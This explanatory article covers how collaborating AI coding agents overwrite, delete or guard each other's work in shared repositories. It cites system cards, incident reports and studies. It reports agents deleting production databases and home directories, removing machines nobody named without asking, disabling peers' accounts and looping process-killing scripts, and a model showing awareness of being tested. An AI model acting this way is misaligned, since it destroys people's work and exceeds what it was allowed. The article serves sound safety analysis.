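# Protecting shared workspaces from destructive or territorial actions by collaborating AI agents

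## Shared workspaces and the ways they get damaged

A shared workspace is a set of files, settings or services that several parties can read and change, such as Wikipedia, the source code of almost any commercial program, or a shared office spreadsheet. People have worked in shared workspaces for decades and have built many safeguards to stop one contributor from wiping out another's work. AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps, such as editing files and running commands, now work in them too. Developers increasingly run several agents at once in one project, where any agent can overwrite, delete or block another's work, usually by accident.

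### How an agent reads and writes

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, gives it tools, instructions and limits. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude-based coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result and repeats. To repair a failing test, for instance, the agent runs the tests, reads the error, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The output of every step goes into the context window, the text the model reads when choosing the next step.

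An agent works from a copy of each file it reads. The harness places the file's contents in the context window, where they stay the same even if someone changes the file on disk a second later. People editing a shared online document see each other's changes as they happen, but an agent has only its last reading unless the harness adds an update, as Claude Code does with a note when a file the agent read earlier changes on disk. When the context window fills up, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary, which can lose details from early on.

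Claude Code has two main tools for writing to files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Edit tool replaces one exact string with another, and by default it fails if the old string is missing or occurs more than once. The Write tool replaces the entire file with whatever the agent supplies.

### Three agents and one settings file

Suppose an online shop keeps this file, `settings.json`:

```
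{
  "timeout_seconds": 30,
  "results_per_page": 20,
  "log_level": "info",
  "old_theme": "blue"
}
```

Three agents have tasks that involve the same shared settings. The payments agent must stop card payments from failing when a bank answers slowly, so it needs a longer timeout. The search agent must make the search page feel quicker, so it needs fewer results per page and, before long, a shorter timeout. The cleanup agent must remove settings that no code uses.

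The shop keeps its code in a repository, which holds the project's files and a record of their saved versions. Most developers use Git for this. A commit is one saved snapshot of the project, with an author, a date, a short message and a pointer to the commit before it. A branch is a named line of commits that can grow without affecting other branches; the official one is usually called `main`. The payments agent might start a branch, change 30 to 60, commit, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into `main` and lets people review the change and automated tests run first. Changes the agent has not yet committed exist only in files on disk, so Git has no snapshot of them.

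Wikis are simpler. Each save normally goes live at once, and the page's revision history keeps every earlier version. Anyone who can edit the page can revert it to any of those versions.

Agents can end up sharing a workspace when a developer opens two sessions in the same folder or asks one session to recruit others. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a setup in which a lead agent breaks a job into a task list, and "teammates" claim tasks and message one another. Each teammate has its own context window and does not inherit the lead's conversation. The guide warns, "Two teammates editing the same file leads to overwrites." Many developers therefore give each agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the same Git repository. Worktrees keep ordinary file edits apart, but *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work*, from the newsletter Popular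 AI (2026), points out that both agents can still connect to the same development database and that Git does not stop one agent from entering the other's folder.

Other agents share a workspace more closely. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lets coding agents edit one set of files at the same time, much as people edit a shared document. It uses a CRDT, a data structure whose copies always converge once they have all received the same edits. Agents can also share a running server instead of files.

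Some agents share a repository because people who don't know each other sent them there. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) cites an earlier count of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. Working at the same time doesn't necessarily cause damage, and in a larger set of 577,045 pairs of simultaneously open pull requests, only 7.38% had any edited file in common. About a third of those overlaps involved only configuration, documentation and similar files, and `package.json`, a settings file for JavaScript projects, was among the most common file names.

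### Four kinds of damage

A *collision* happens when two parties change the same thing, or things that depend on each other, without knowing it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, make this exact. Give every file a version number that rises by one with each write, and record, for every file *g* that an agent has read, the version it saw. The agent's next write is valid only if

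*v*<sub>seen</sub>(*g*) = *v*<sub>current</sub>(*g*) for every file *g* it has read.

The condition can fail in two ways. If the file the agent is about to write has changed since the agent read it, that is a direct conflict. If another file it read has changed, that is a stale dependency. For example, the search agent reads the 30-second timeout and writes retry code in another file to suit it, but meanwhile the payments agent has changed the timeout to 60. The test is cautious, since even a harmless change to the log level would invalidate the search agent's write. It also misses semantic conflicts, in which two changes don't conflict in the text but still don't work together. Liu and colleagues give the example of two agents that write the same helper function with different signatures. Hall (2026), in a developer's blog post called *AI agent collisions*, argues that collisions mostly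 happen at interfaces, as when one agent changes the shape of the data a server returns and another builds a page that expects the old shape.

A *destructive action* removes or corrupts work and is hard or impossible to undo. If the cleanup agent deletes a folder of test orders that nobody has backed up, the loss is the same whether it did so by accident or after reasoning about it.

In a *conflict loop*, known on wikis as an edit war, two or more parties repeatedly undo or block each other's work. For example, the payments agent sets the timeout to 60, the search agent finds search slow and sets it to 5, payments start failing, and the payments agent sets it to 60 again. This can happen without either agent knowing that the other exists, because each may only notice that the value is wrong again. Hall describes agents that use up tokens, the units of text in which model use is billed, by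 repeatedly "fixing" each other's changes, though he offers this as a scenario, not a measurement.

An agent takes a *territorial action* when it marks something as its own, or defends it against others, beyond what its task needs. The payments agent would act territorially if it installed a script that restored the 60 whenever anyone changed it, or if it removed the search agent's permission to edit the file. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with incompatible orders on one server disabled each other's user accounts and wrote scripts that killed competing processes on a loop.

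None of the four kinds of damage requires malice. Wikipedia defines vandalism as editing in an intentionally disruptive or malicious way, so the word poorly describes most of what agents do to each other. Three questions distinguish the four kinds, and they are easier to answer than whether an agent meant harm.

| | Did the actor know the work was someone else's? | Can the change be undone? | Did the task require it? |
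|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | No | Often, if anybody notices | Usually, on both sides |
| Destructive action | Either | No, or only at high cost | Either |
| Conflict loop | Often not at first | Yes, and the parties keep doing so | Each party's task appears to |
| Territorial action | Yes | Either | No |

These categories overlap because each is defined by a different feature of the event. In a collision, an agent acts without knowing what another is doing. A destructive action causes loss, a loop involves repeated actions, and a territorial action defends something against other agents. An agent that deletes a rival's only copy to keep control of a file is therefore acting both destructively and territorially.

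Of the three, knowledge is the hardest to establish for people, because they can always claim they forgot. An agent can be said to have known that work belonged to someone else if its context window contained evidence of this when it acted. Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result to a plain text file, so an investigator can often check. But compression may have removed the evidence, and an agent that delegates to a subagent receives only the final result, not the steps. Two sessions that one developer runs on one machine will also normally commit under that developer's name, so the history may not show that there were two sessions.

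Whether a change can be undone depends on who has to undo it and which tool made it. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, favors actions that the assistant can easily reverse itself over actions that leave the user with work to do. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, and the user can restore that snapshot. But Anthropic notes that these snapshots do not cover files changed by shell commands, and normally miss edits from other sessions running at the same time. They also do not cover databases or deployed services. A one-line command can therefore be much harder to undo than a one-line edit that looks equally small in a transcript.

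An agent's permissions (what it is technically able to change) are usually much broader than its scope (what the task requires it to change). OpenAI tells its models to stay strictly within the agreed scope, even when going beyond it seems to benefit the user. A task may also require less than it first appears to. In one *Model Spec* example, a user explicitly asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead. The user wanted a tidy inbox, which didn't require permanent deletion.

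### Hard cases

**An agent deletes code that it rightly judges dead.** The cleanup agent searches the project, finds that nothing uses `old_theme`, and removes the line in a commit. Its task called for the deletion and anyone can restore the line, so this is maintenance. If a fourth agent has an unmerged branch that uses `old_theme`, the two changes collide, even though the cleanup agent was right about every file it could see. If the dead code was somebody's uncommitted draft, deleting it is destructive even if the agent judged correctly, because nobody else can check that judgment once the code is gone.

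**A maintainer reverts a bad edit.** This is none of the four kinds of damage, even though the maintainer deliberately removes someone else's work. Looking after the page is the maintainer's job, and the rejected version stays in the revision history. The same action becomes a problem if the other party restores the edit and the maintainer reverts it again, or if the maintainer reverts good edits because a newcomer made them.

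**An agent rewrites a peer's correct function in its own style.** The agent knowingly made a reversible change that the task did not require, so the rewrite is out of scope. It is less clear whether the rewrite is territorial, because models have strong habits and an agent might restyle any function it opened, including its own from the day before. An experimenter could test this by changing only the author's name on the function and seeing whether the rewriting stops. If it does, the author's identity affected the agent's behavior, and a territorial reading becomes plausible. The case gets much stronger if the agent also undoes the peer's later changes to keep its style in place. A name on a piece of code is weak evidence of territoriality by itself, because labels can also serve the task. Liu and colleagues, for example, instruct their agents to label code with its author and purpose so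 that others can work around it.

**An agent can erase another agent's change by saving an old copy of a shared file.** At 10:00 the payments agent reads `settings.json`. At 10:05 the search agent changes `results_per_page` from 20 to 10. At 10:10 the payments agent sets the timeout to 60 by writing back the whole file from its copy, which resets the results to 20. This is a plain collision, and a direct conflict in Liu and colleagues' terms. Both changes would have survived if the payments agent had used the Edit tool to replace only the timeout. Anthropic says its older models must read an existing file before overwriting it, while newer ones can under some conditions overwrite a file they have not read in that session. If the harness had warned the payments agent that the file had changed and the agent had saved its old copy anyway, the resulting file would be the same, but the agent would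 no longer have the excuse that it didn't know.

Agents can also avoid a collision by learning each other's plans before they edit. *MPAC* (2026) describes a protocol through which agents announce what they intend to change. In a demonstration, one agent wanted to fix a security bug in `auth.py` and another wanted to reorganize the same file. Both announced their plans and concluded that the security fix should go first, although their edits overlapped as much as they would have without the announcements.

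Whether a command does damage, and what kind, depends on where an agent runs it and why. `git reset --hard origin/main` makes the current branch and its files match the last version of `main` that Git fetched from the server, and discards uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. An agent that runs it in its own worktree to drop a failed experiment harms nobody, but running it in a folder that others use can be a destructive action. Popular AI recounts a user report from March 2026 in which a second Claude Code agent gave up on its worktree and ran this command in the main checkout, erasing about two days of uncommitted work. This is one developer's account and doesn't show how often this happens. Two agents that each run the command to clear away what the other has just done are in a conflict loop. An agent that schedules it every minute to keep others' changes out of a shared folder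 is defending territory.

Wikis, version control and shared documents have safeguards against most of these problems, such as page protection and file locks, but their designers mostly had in mind human editors, who type slowly, remember past arguments and care what colleagues think of them. Which of those safeguards still work when the editors are AI agents?

The other question is whether agents compete over their output or guard it, as people often do, or only appear to. Anthropic's experiments so far give mixed evidence. When agents built a game together, those running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, two of the company's 2026 models, avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. They may have been guarding their work, or sensibly staying out of trouble. This behavior is territorial in the sense used here only if an agent also tries to keep others out.

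## How AI agents destroy others' work by accident

An agent can erase a colleague's work without competing for anything, usually by running a routine command in a place whose current contents it doesn't fully know. People make this mistake too, but agents issue commands faster and often run unsupervised. In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, and all its volume-level backups, with one request to the hosting provider Railway. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the request took nine seconds and the crisis that followed lasted 30 hours. Railway restored the data from internal disaster backups that it did not advertise.

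### Stale copies, resets and cleanups

An agent can destroy another's work simply by saving an outdated copy of a file, as the shop's payments agent did when it saved its old version of the settings file and undid the search agent's change from 20 results to 10. This causes no error, and when the payments agent checks its own work, it finds the timeout at 60, as intended. If the search agent had already committed its change, Git records the return to 20 as if it were deliberate. Otherwise, the 10 never appears in the history. An agent may spend many minutes on tests and other files between reading a file and writing it, so others have time to change it.

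Resets are more dangerous because they act on a whole folder, including edits the agent never made or saw. Git blocks a plain `git switch` to another branch if it would overwrite uncommitted changes, but an agent may treat this as an error to work around and add the option that discards the changes. If the switch doesn't conflict with the uncommitted edits, Git carries them over to the new branch. The next agent to run `git add -A` and commit will then commit a peer's half-finished work to the wrong branch.

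OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report for one of the models behind the company's coding agent Codex, warns that simple requests like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations. Its four examples can all destroy other people's work:

| Command | Why an agent might run it | What others can lose |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | To drop a failed attempt | All uncommitted changes to tracked files in the folder |
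| `git clean -xfd` | To remove build leftovers | New files nobody has committed, and files Git ignores, such as local settings |
| `git push --force` | To publish a rewritten branch | Commits that others have pushed to that branch in the meantime |
| `rm -rf` | To delete a temporary folder | Everything under the path, with no copy in the Trash |

An agent can destroy work during a cleanup when it misidentifies what it is deleting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes an example from the company's own staff. A user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the processes running on them and force-removed worktrees, which shows that separate worktrees don't protect work from an agent that deletes them. The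 model later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

### How a rebase erased 25 drafts

On September 15, 2026, a Claude Code session and a subagent it had started were working in the same folder. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the Git history and a run log.

The parent session was in the middle of a rebase, which reapplies a branch's commits, one at a time, on top of a newer version of the project. When a commit clashes with the newer version, Git pauses. The user can then resolve the clash and run `git rebase --continue`, or drop the commit with `git rebase --skip`.

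1. The parent starts the rebase. Git normally refuses to begin one if tracked files have uncommitted changes, so at this point there is nothing to lose.
2. Git reaches a conflict and stops halfway.
3. The subagent appends 25 drafts of posts to a file that Git tracks, and reports success. It has also produced 26 media files that Git does not track.
4. The parent runs `git rebase --skip`, one of the options Git suggests. To clear away the half-merged files, Git resets every tracked file in the folder to its last committed state.
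5. The 25 drafts disappear. The media files survive, because this kind of reset leaves untracked files alone.

Git could not restore the drafts because nobody had committed or staged them. By chance, the subagent had left a copy outside the repository, and the commit that restored the file added 37 lines and removed 12.

This is one team's account of its own accident, but anyone can check the mechanism with rulestack's published five-minute reproduction, which uses three `echo` commands in place of the AI subagent. Git checked for unsaved work in step 1, but the work didn't arrive until step 3. That check is adequate if only the person resolving the conflict is changing files in the folder, which is nearly always true of a human developer on a laptop. `git rebase --continue` would have been safer because, unlike `--skip`, it refuses to proceed while tracked files contain unstaged changes.

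The parent had launched the subagent itself, so it had evidence that another agent was working. Running `git status` just before the skip would have listed the drafts file as modified. But the command didn't require that check, and the parent could destroy the drafts without reading any of them.

### Training Codex to leave a user's edits alone

Agents also destroy edits they have noticed. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. A plausible reason is that in most training tasks only the agent changes the files, so an unexpected change usually means the agent made a mistake earlier, and reverting to a known state is sensible. When someone else is editing the same files, reverting them deletes that editor's work.

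OpenAI addressed this problem in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during these attempts, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them. In the shop example, the simulated user might change the timeout to 45 just after the payments agent had set it to 60. The agent would earn the reward by leaving the timeout at 45, even if it had good reasons for 60.

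OpenAI also built an evaluation of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores below come from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and the GPT-5.6 card. A score of 1 means the model never destroyed anything in the test.

| Model | Avoided destroying work | Avoided it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – |
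| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The first four scores rise steadily, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the simulated user, because the models differ in other ways. Isolating that effect would require training the same model with and without the conflicting edits. The scores also don't measure how often Codex destroys work in ordinary use, because the test deliberately introduces conflicting edits. GPT-5.2-Codex still failed about a quarter of the time despite training with the simulated user.

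The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results should be compared with each other and not with the 2025 results, because OpenAI changed the prompting in between. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it kept the training and added new instructions to the Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes these instructions, which are meant to make the model clear up conflicting edits with the user before it proceeds. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wanted more autonomy and tried to get the same care from training, without relying on extra cautious prompting. The largest model's avoidance score was 0.83, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI fairly calls this slightly lower, but failures rose from 12 in a hundred to 17.

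The last column matters because an agent can avoid overwriting others' work by doing nothing. GPT-5.5 avoided destroying work in 88% of cases but both avoided it and completed the task in only 44%, so half of its careful runs ended without a correct result. The tasks are hard, and some of those runs would have failed even without a second editor. Still, a developer choosing a model for a shared folder needs both numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more destructive than GPT-5.5 and completed just as many tasks without destroying work.

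A result in the GPT-5.6 card also bears on whether these losses are accidents. OpenAI had another model read the tested model's written reasoning and try to detect whether the agent had mishandled the user's changes. This was easier with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol more explicitly described its plans to delete, revert or modify what was already in the workspace. OpenAI cautions that clearer descriptions don't imply more destruction. They do imply that in some of these cases the agent had seen the existing work and decided to remove it, though without hostility.

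### The deletions of summer 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on July 9, 2026, with a warning that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. Within days, developers reported lost files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two cases. In one, the agent reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests," which cleared the tables of a database. Such tests often empty a database first to start from a known state, which is harmless if the database exists only for testing. In the other, the technology investor Matt Shumer lost "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac to an `rm -rf` command.

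OpenAI's Codex has deleted users' home directories by mistake, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex and whom Willison (2026) quoted on July 16. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports and found that this happened most often when the user had given Codex full access to the machine and turned off both the sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, and an automatic reviewer of risky commands. The model then tried to use `$HOME` for a temporary directory and deleted the user's real home directory instead.

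`$HOME` is a variable that contains the location of the user's personal folder. Many programs keep their settings there, so pointing it at an empty folder for a while is a reasonable way to run a clean test. The following commands show one way this can go wrong:

```
export HOME=/tmp/test-home    # first command
run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"                # later command, in a new shell
```

If all three lines run in one shell, the last deletes a temporary folder. If the harness starts a new shell for each command, the first line's setting is lost before the last line runs, and `$HOME` again refers to the folder with all the user's documents. The command looks the same in both cases, so someone skimming the transcript could easily approve it.

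OpenAI first responded with promises. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux said that accidental deletions happened "extremely rarely" and that OpenAI would update the model's instructions, guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. By August 20, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) had relayed press reports that Codex now verified a deletion's target before carrying it out. 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an anonymous digest and so a weaker source, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables like `$HOME` and did further reinforcement learning.

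Verifying the target is the most general of these fixes, since it doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at the wrong path. It would probably not have saved rulestack's drafts, because `git rebase --skip` isn't a deletion command and the parent ran it in the right folder. The sandbox has a similar gap. By default, it restricts Codex's file edits to the current workspace, which protects the rest of the computer but not the work of another agent in the same workspace.

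### Rates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the resources easy to confuse, but left a safe way to complete each task. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests, Terra and Luna in 2.4%, and Astra in 0.0%. OpenAI then repeated the tests with a written policy, included by default for users, that told the models when to stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, the rate was 0.0% for all four models. At least in this setting, a few paragraphs of instructions reduced GPT-5.6's destructive actions as much as a new generation of training did.

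The other set comes from replaying 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to a certain point and had each model produce the next turn using simulated tools. An automated monitor then graded the result. A grade of 3 or higher means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol received 73 such grades, or about one in every 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, or about one in every 1,600. These rates include offenses that destroy nothing, such as uploading code to an unapproved service, so the rate of destruction alone must be lower.

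How reassuring this is depends on how many agents are at work. If a company's agents carried out a thousand such tasks a day, Sol's rate would give more than one serious flag a day, and Astra's would give about two every three days. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have made its results look better than its usual behavior. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

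Complaints have continued under GPT-6. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, a report on Codex's public issue tracker, lasertiger accuses GPT-6 Sol (a different model from Astra) of wrecking a server's core software and its containers, at a cost of more than $10,000. Nobody has confirmed the story, and one angry user's report can't show how often this happens.

### Does the training protect another agent's edits?

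OpenAI trained Codex with a simulated user, and its evaluation also inserts changes on a user's behalf. In a shared workspace, an unexpected edit may well come from another agent. There are decent reasons to expect the training to carry over to such edits. An uncommitted change on disk doesn't record its author, so an agent often can't tell whether a person or another agent made it. The simulated user was also software, so anything the model learned about leaving edits alone came from edits made by a program.

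The problem is harder when the agent knows who made the edit. OpenAI trains its models to give more weight to instructions from developers and users than to text from third parties. A model could therefore have learned from the simulated user either to leave other parties' work alone or to defer to the person in charge. Both rules earn the same reward in training, but only the first protects another agent's work.

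Some evidence suggests that models treat other agents differently from users, though it concerns messages, not edits. OpenAI gave models a browsing task and access to a message board it had filled with improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. This is clearly an improvement in security. But a model that has learned to give a stranger's messages no authority might also give little weight to a stranger's edits, and the test didn't measure this.

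A lead agent that treated every teammate's edit like the user's would be useless as a reviewer, because it couldn't reject a broken function. A team needs a rule closer to the one a considerate colleague follows, which is to find out whose work something is and whether they still need it before removing it. The Codex CLI's instruction to clear up conflicts with the user covers part of this when a user is present. When a team of agents runs overnight, there may be nobody to answer, and the agent has to wait or guess. An instruction not to revert changes the agent did not make would, as written, apply to a peer's edits, but it gives no guidance to an agent whose job includes reverting some of them.

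The training also seems narrow because it rewards leaving visible edits in place, which does little to stop a model from mistaking its target or failing to ask. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on leaving users' edits alone, but those two errors led it to delete home folders and force-remove worktrees on machines nobody had named. The rebase that erased the drafts was similar, since the parent never had to decide whether to keep them.

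OpenAI could test whether its model protects a teammate's edits as well as a user's by making small changes to its existing evaluation. It could insert the same edits into the same tasks, but tell the agent in one run that they came from the user, in another that they came from a teammate, and in a third name no author. If the avoidance score dropped for the teammate's edits, the model would have learned to defer to users. A second version could insert the edit while the agent is halfway through a rebase, to measure whether it checks the folder again before running the next command.

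## Territorial behavior in human teams and in AI teams

People can damage a shared workspace by keeping others away from work they regard as their own, even if they delete nothing. Researchers call this territoriality and have studied it in offices, on Wikipedia and in shared documents. AI agents could have learned the habit from human writing or could acquire it in training, but much of what looks territorial in an agent has a simpler explanation.

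### How people guard their work

Brown, Lawrence and Robinson published an influential account of territoriality in organizations in 2005. *When Territoriality Meets Agency* (Gardner, Munyon and colleagues, 2018) summarizes their view that people use territorial behavior to establish, communicate, maintain and restore claims of ownership over desks and computers, but also over ideas and job roles. This behavior stems from "psychological ownership", the feeling that something is "mine" and that I may decide how others use it, regardless of who legally owns it.

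A programmer might establish and communicate a claim to a file in a codebase by putting her name at the top. She might maintain the claim by insisting on approving every change, and restore it by reverting an edit that a colleague made while she was on holiday. Some defenses come before any intrusion. Gardner and colleagues give the example of an office worker who sets a password so that the night cleaners can't use the computer. Other defenses come afterwards. Brown and Robinson studied how an intrusion provokes anger and then a defense in *Reactions to Territorial Infringement* (2011).

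People can react pettily when someone questions the originality of work they feel they own. In one of five studies described by the Wisconsin School of Business, participants designed a folder for children's educational materials. An assistant then remarked that the design looked just like someone else's and, on her way out, dropped her pen on purpose as if by accident. Participants who felt strong ownership of their design didn't tell her she had dropped it.

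Wikipedia is a harder case, because nobody there owns an article and some articles benefit from a guardian. Thom-Santelli (2009), in *Expressing Territoriality in Collaborative Activity*, defines territoriality as "the expression of ownership towards an object" and lists marking, control and defense as typical behaviors. Thom-Santelli, Cosley and Gay (2009), in *What's mine is mine*, found about 1,100 articles whose discussion pages carried a notice that someone was maintaining them, and interviewed 15 of the editors who used the notice. These editors announced their ownership, marked boundaries and asserted control, in the researchers' words, "for the sake of quality". The researchers suggest that this behavior helps Wikipedia keep its experts but may put newcomers off. Since the interviewees had all volunteered as maintainers, the study can't show how common such guarding is among editors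 in general.

Wikipedia's policy on the ownership of content forbids anyone, however expert, to act as the owner of a page, but it allows stewardship. Stewards and owners may both watch an article closely, revert bad edits and ask newcomers to discuss large changes first. But an owner also finds reasons to remove strangers' good edits, which a steward would keep. One of the policy's warning signs is an editor who reverts a change as "unnecessary" without arguing that it makes the article worse.

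### People treat AI agents as their creators' territory

People have already become territorial about AI agents, treating them as property rather than as owners. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, gave 30 people in 14 groups a shared text editor for a week. Users could create agents by writing profiles that described each agent's role, expertise and skills. Everyone in a group could see, use and edit all of that group's profiles. The agents commented on the text but could not change it directly.

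The groups created 39 agents but updated agent profiles only 11 times, and the agent's own creator made ten of those updates. In interviews, all but two groups said that an agent belonged to whoever had made it. One participant partly identified the agents with their creator: "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda." Some said they knew what to expect from an agent they had written themselves, and others didn't want to come back and find that a colleague had changed their agent.

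This ownership didn't extend to what the agents produced. Users accepted 136 suggestions that agents had made in reply to a person's comment, and in 48 cases the user who accepted the suggestion had not written the comment. The interviews also suggest that people keep control over an agent while sharing its output. The eleven updates would be weak evidence on their own, and people may have had no need to rewrite a colleague's agent.

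A person who feels this way might well tell an agent to protect "my" section of a document. Any territoriality would then be the person's, since the agent would be keeping others out because its task required it.

### What would count as territorial behavior in an agent

Researchers can ask people whether something feels like theirs, but asking a language model is much less informative. The model was trained on text in which people talk about their possessions, so it can produce similar statements however it treats a file. Behavior is therefore the useful evidence. To show convincingly that an agent is territorial, researchers would need to observe it marking work as its own and resisting changes to that work when its task gives it no reason to do either.

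Neither of the first two conditions means much alone, since labels can serve the task and good reviewers often resist changes. The absence of a reason is the most important condition and the hardest to establish, because at least three other things can make an agent resist changes to its work.

**Goal persistence.** The shop's payments agent sets the timeout to 60 seconds, a teammate lowers it to 45, and the payments agent changes it back. If slow banks take 50 seconds to answer, the 45-second timeout breaks their payments, and the agent is just doing its job. An experimenter could check for territorial behavior by having the teammate replace the single timeout with a separate one for each bank, so that every payment still succeeds. An agent whose goal is successful payments should accept this change, and one that still restores its own line looks territorial. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible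 orders, each had a reason to keep its own version in place, but hardly a reason to go as far as locking others out.

**Preferring one's own output.** A model that reviews code may give higher marks to code that resembles what it would have written. This stylistic bias doesn't require a sense of ownership. If the whole team runs on one model, the bias should favor a teammate's function about as much as the agent's own, since the same model wrote both. An agent that still prefers its own function must be responding to something else, such as the author's name or its memory of writing the function.

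In human studies, too, it can be hard to tell territorial behavior from justified criticism. Thom-Santelli, Cosley and Gay (2010) had experts and novices label part of a museum's collection with a shared mobile app. The experts felt more ownership of their labels and were more likely to rate other people's contributions negatively. They may have been defending their territory, but they also knew more about the collection, and their negative ratings may have been right.

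Two agents can divide labor by agreeing to work on separate files, which prevents conflicting edits. Either agent should still be free to edit the other's files when there is a good reason. If the search agent finds and fixes a bug in the payments code, a payments agent that agreed to the split only to divide labor will keep the fix.

### Eighty agents build a game

In the largest published experiment on ordinary teamwork among agents, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Every swarm ran for 12 hours on one of five models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 5.

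This set-up gave the agents no conflicting goals. One version of the prompt contained instructions to form teams and work together, a second described which kinds of team to form, and a third made one agent the CEO, with the rest instructed to take assignments from it. All three versions led to bad games that didn't run at human speed and had interfaces players could barely understand.

Anthropic measured teamwork in two ways. One was the fraction of pull requests that the swarm merged into the main version of the game. The other, which Anthropic calls code sharing, captures how far an agent works in files that others also write. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. To get a single score for the agent, Anthropic averages over its files and gives more weight to those of which it wrote more. If *p*<sub>f</sub> is the fraction of file *f* that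 the agent wrote, then

code sharing = Σ *p*<sub>f</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>f</sub>) / Σ *p*<sub>f</sub>

Suppose the payments agent has worked on two files of 100 lines each:

| File | Lines by the payments agent | Lines by others | *p*<sub>f</sub> | 1 − *p*<sub>f</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `payments.js` | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `settings.js` | 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. A plain average of the last column would be 0.5, but the weighted score is lower because this agent did most of its work in a file it wrote almost alone. If three agents had each written a third of both files, each would score 0.67. An agent that works only on files no one else has worked on scores 0.

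The five models behaved in three different ways.

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and fewer still in larger swarms | Agents worked in the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Low: the typical agent wrote nearly all of each of its files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, roughly a dozen per agent, and both left most of them unmerged. Typically, a pull request conflicted with another and the agents abandoned it. This is wasteful but close to the opposite of territorial behavior, because an agent determined to defend its code would have tried hard to get it merged.

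Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview solved the merging problem "only by hardly working together at all". The code-sharing score doesn't show whether their agents were guarding files or just staying out of each other's way, because it would be equally low in both cases. Anthropic also averaged the results over its three prompts, two of which set up teams or assignments, so some of the separation may have come from the instructions.

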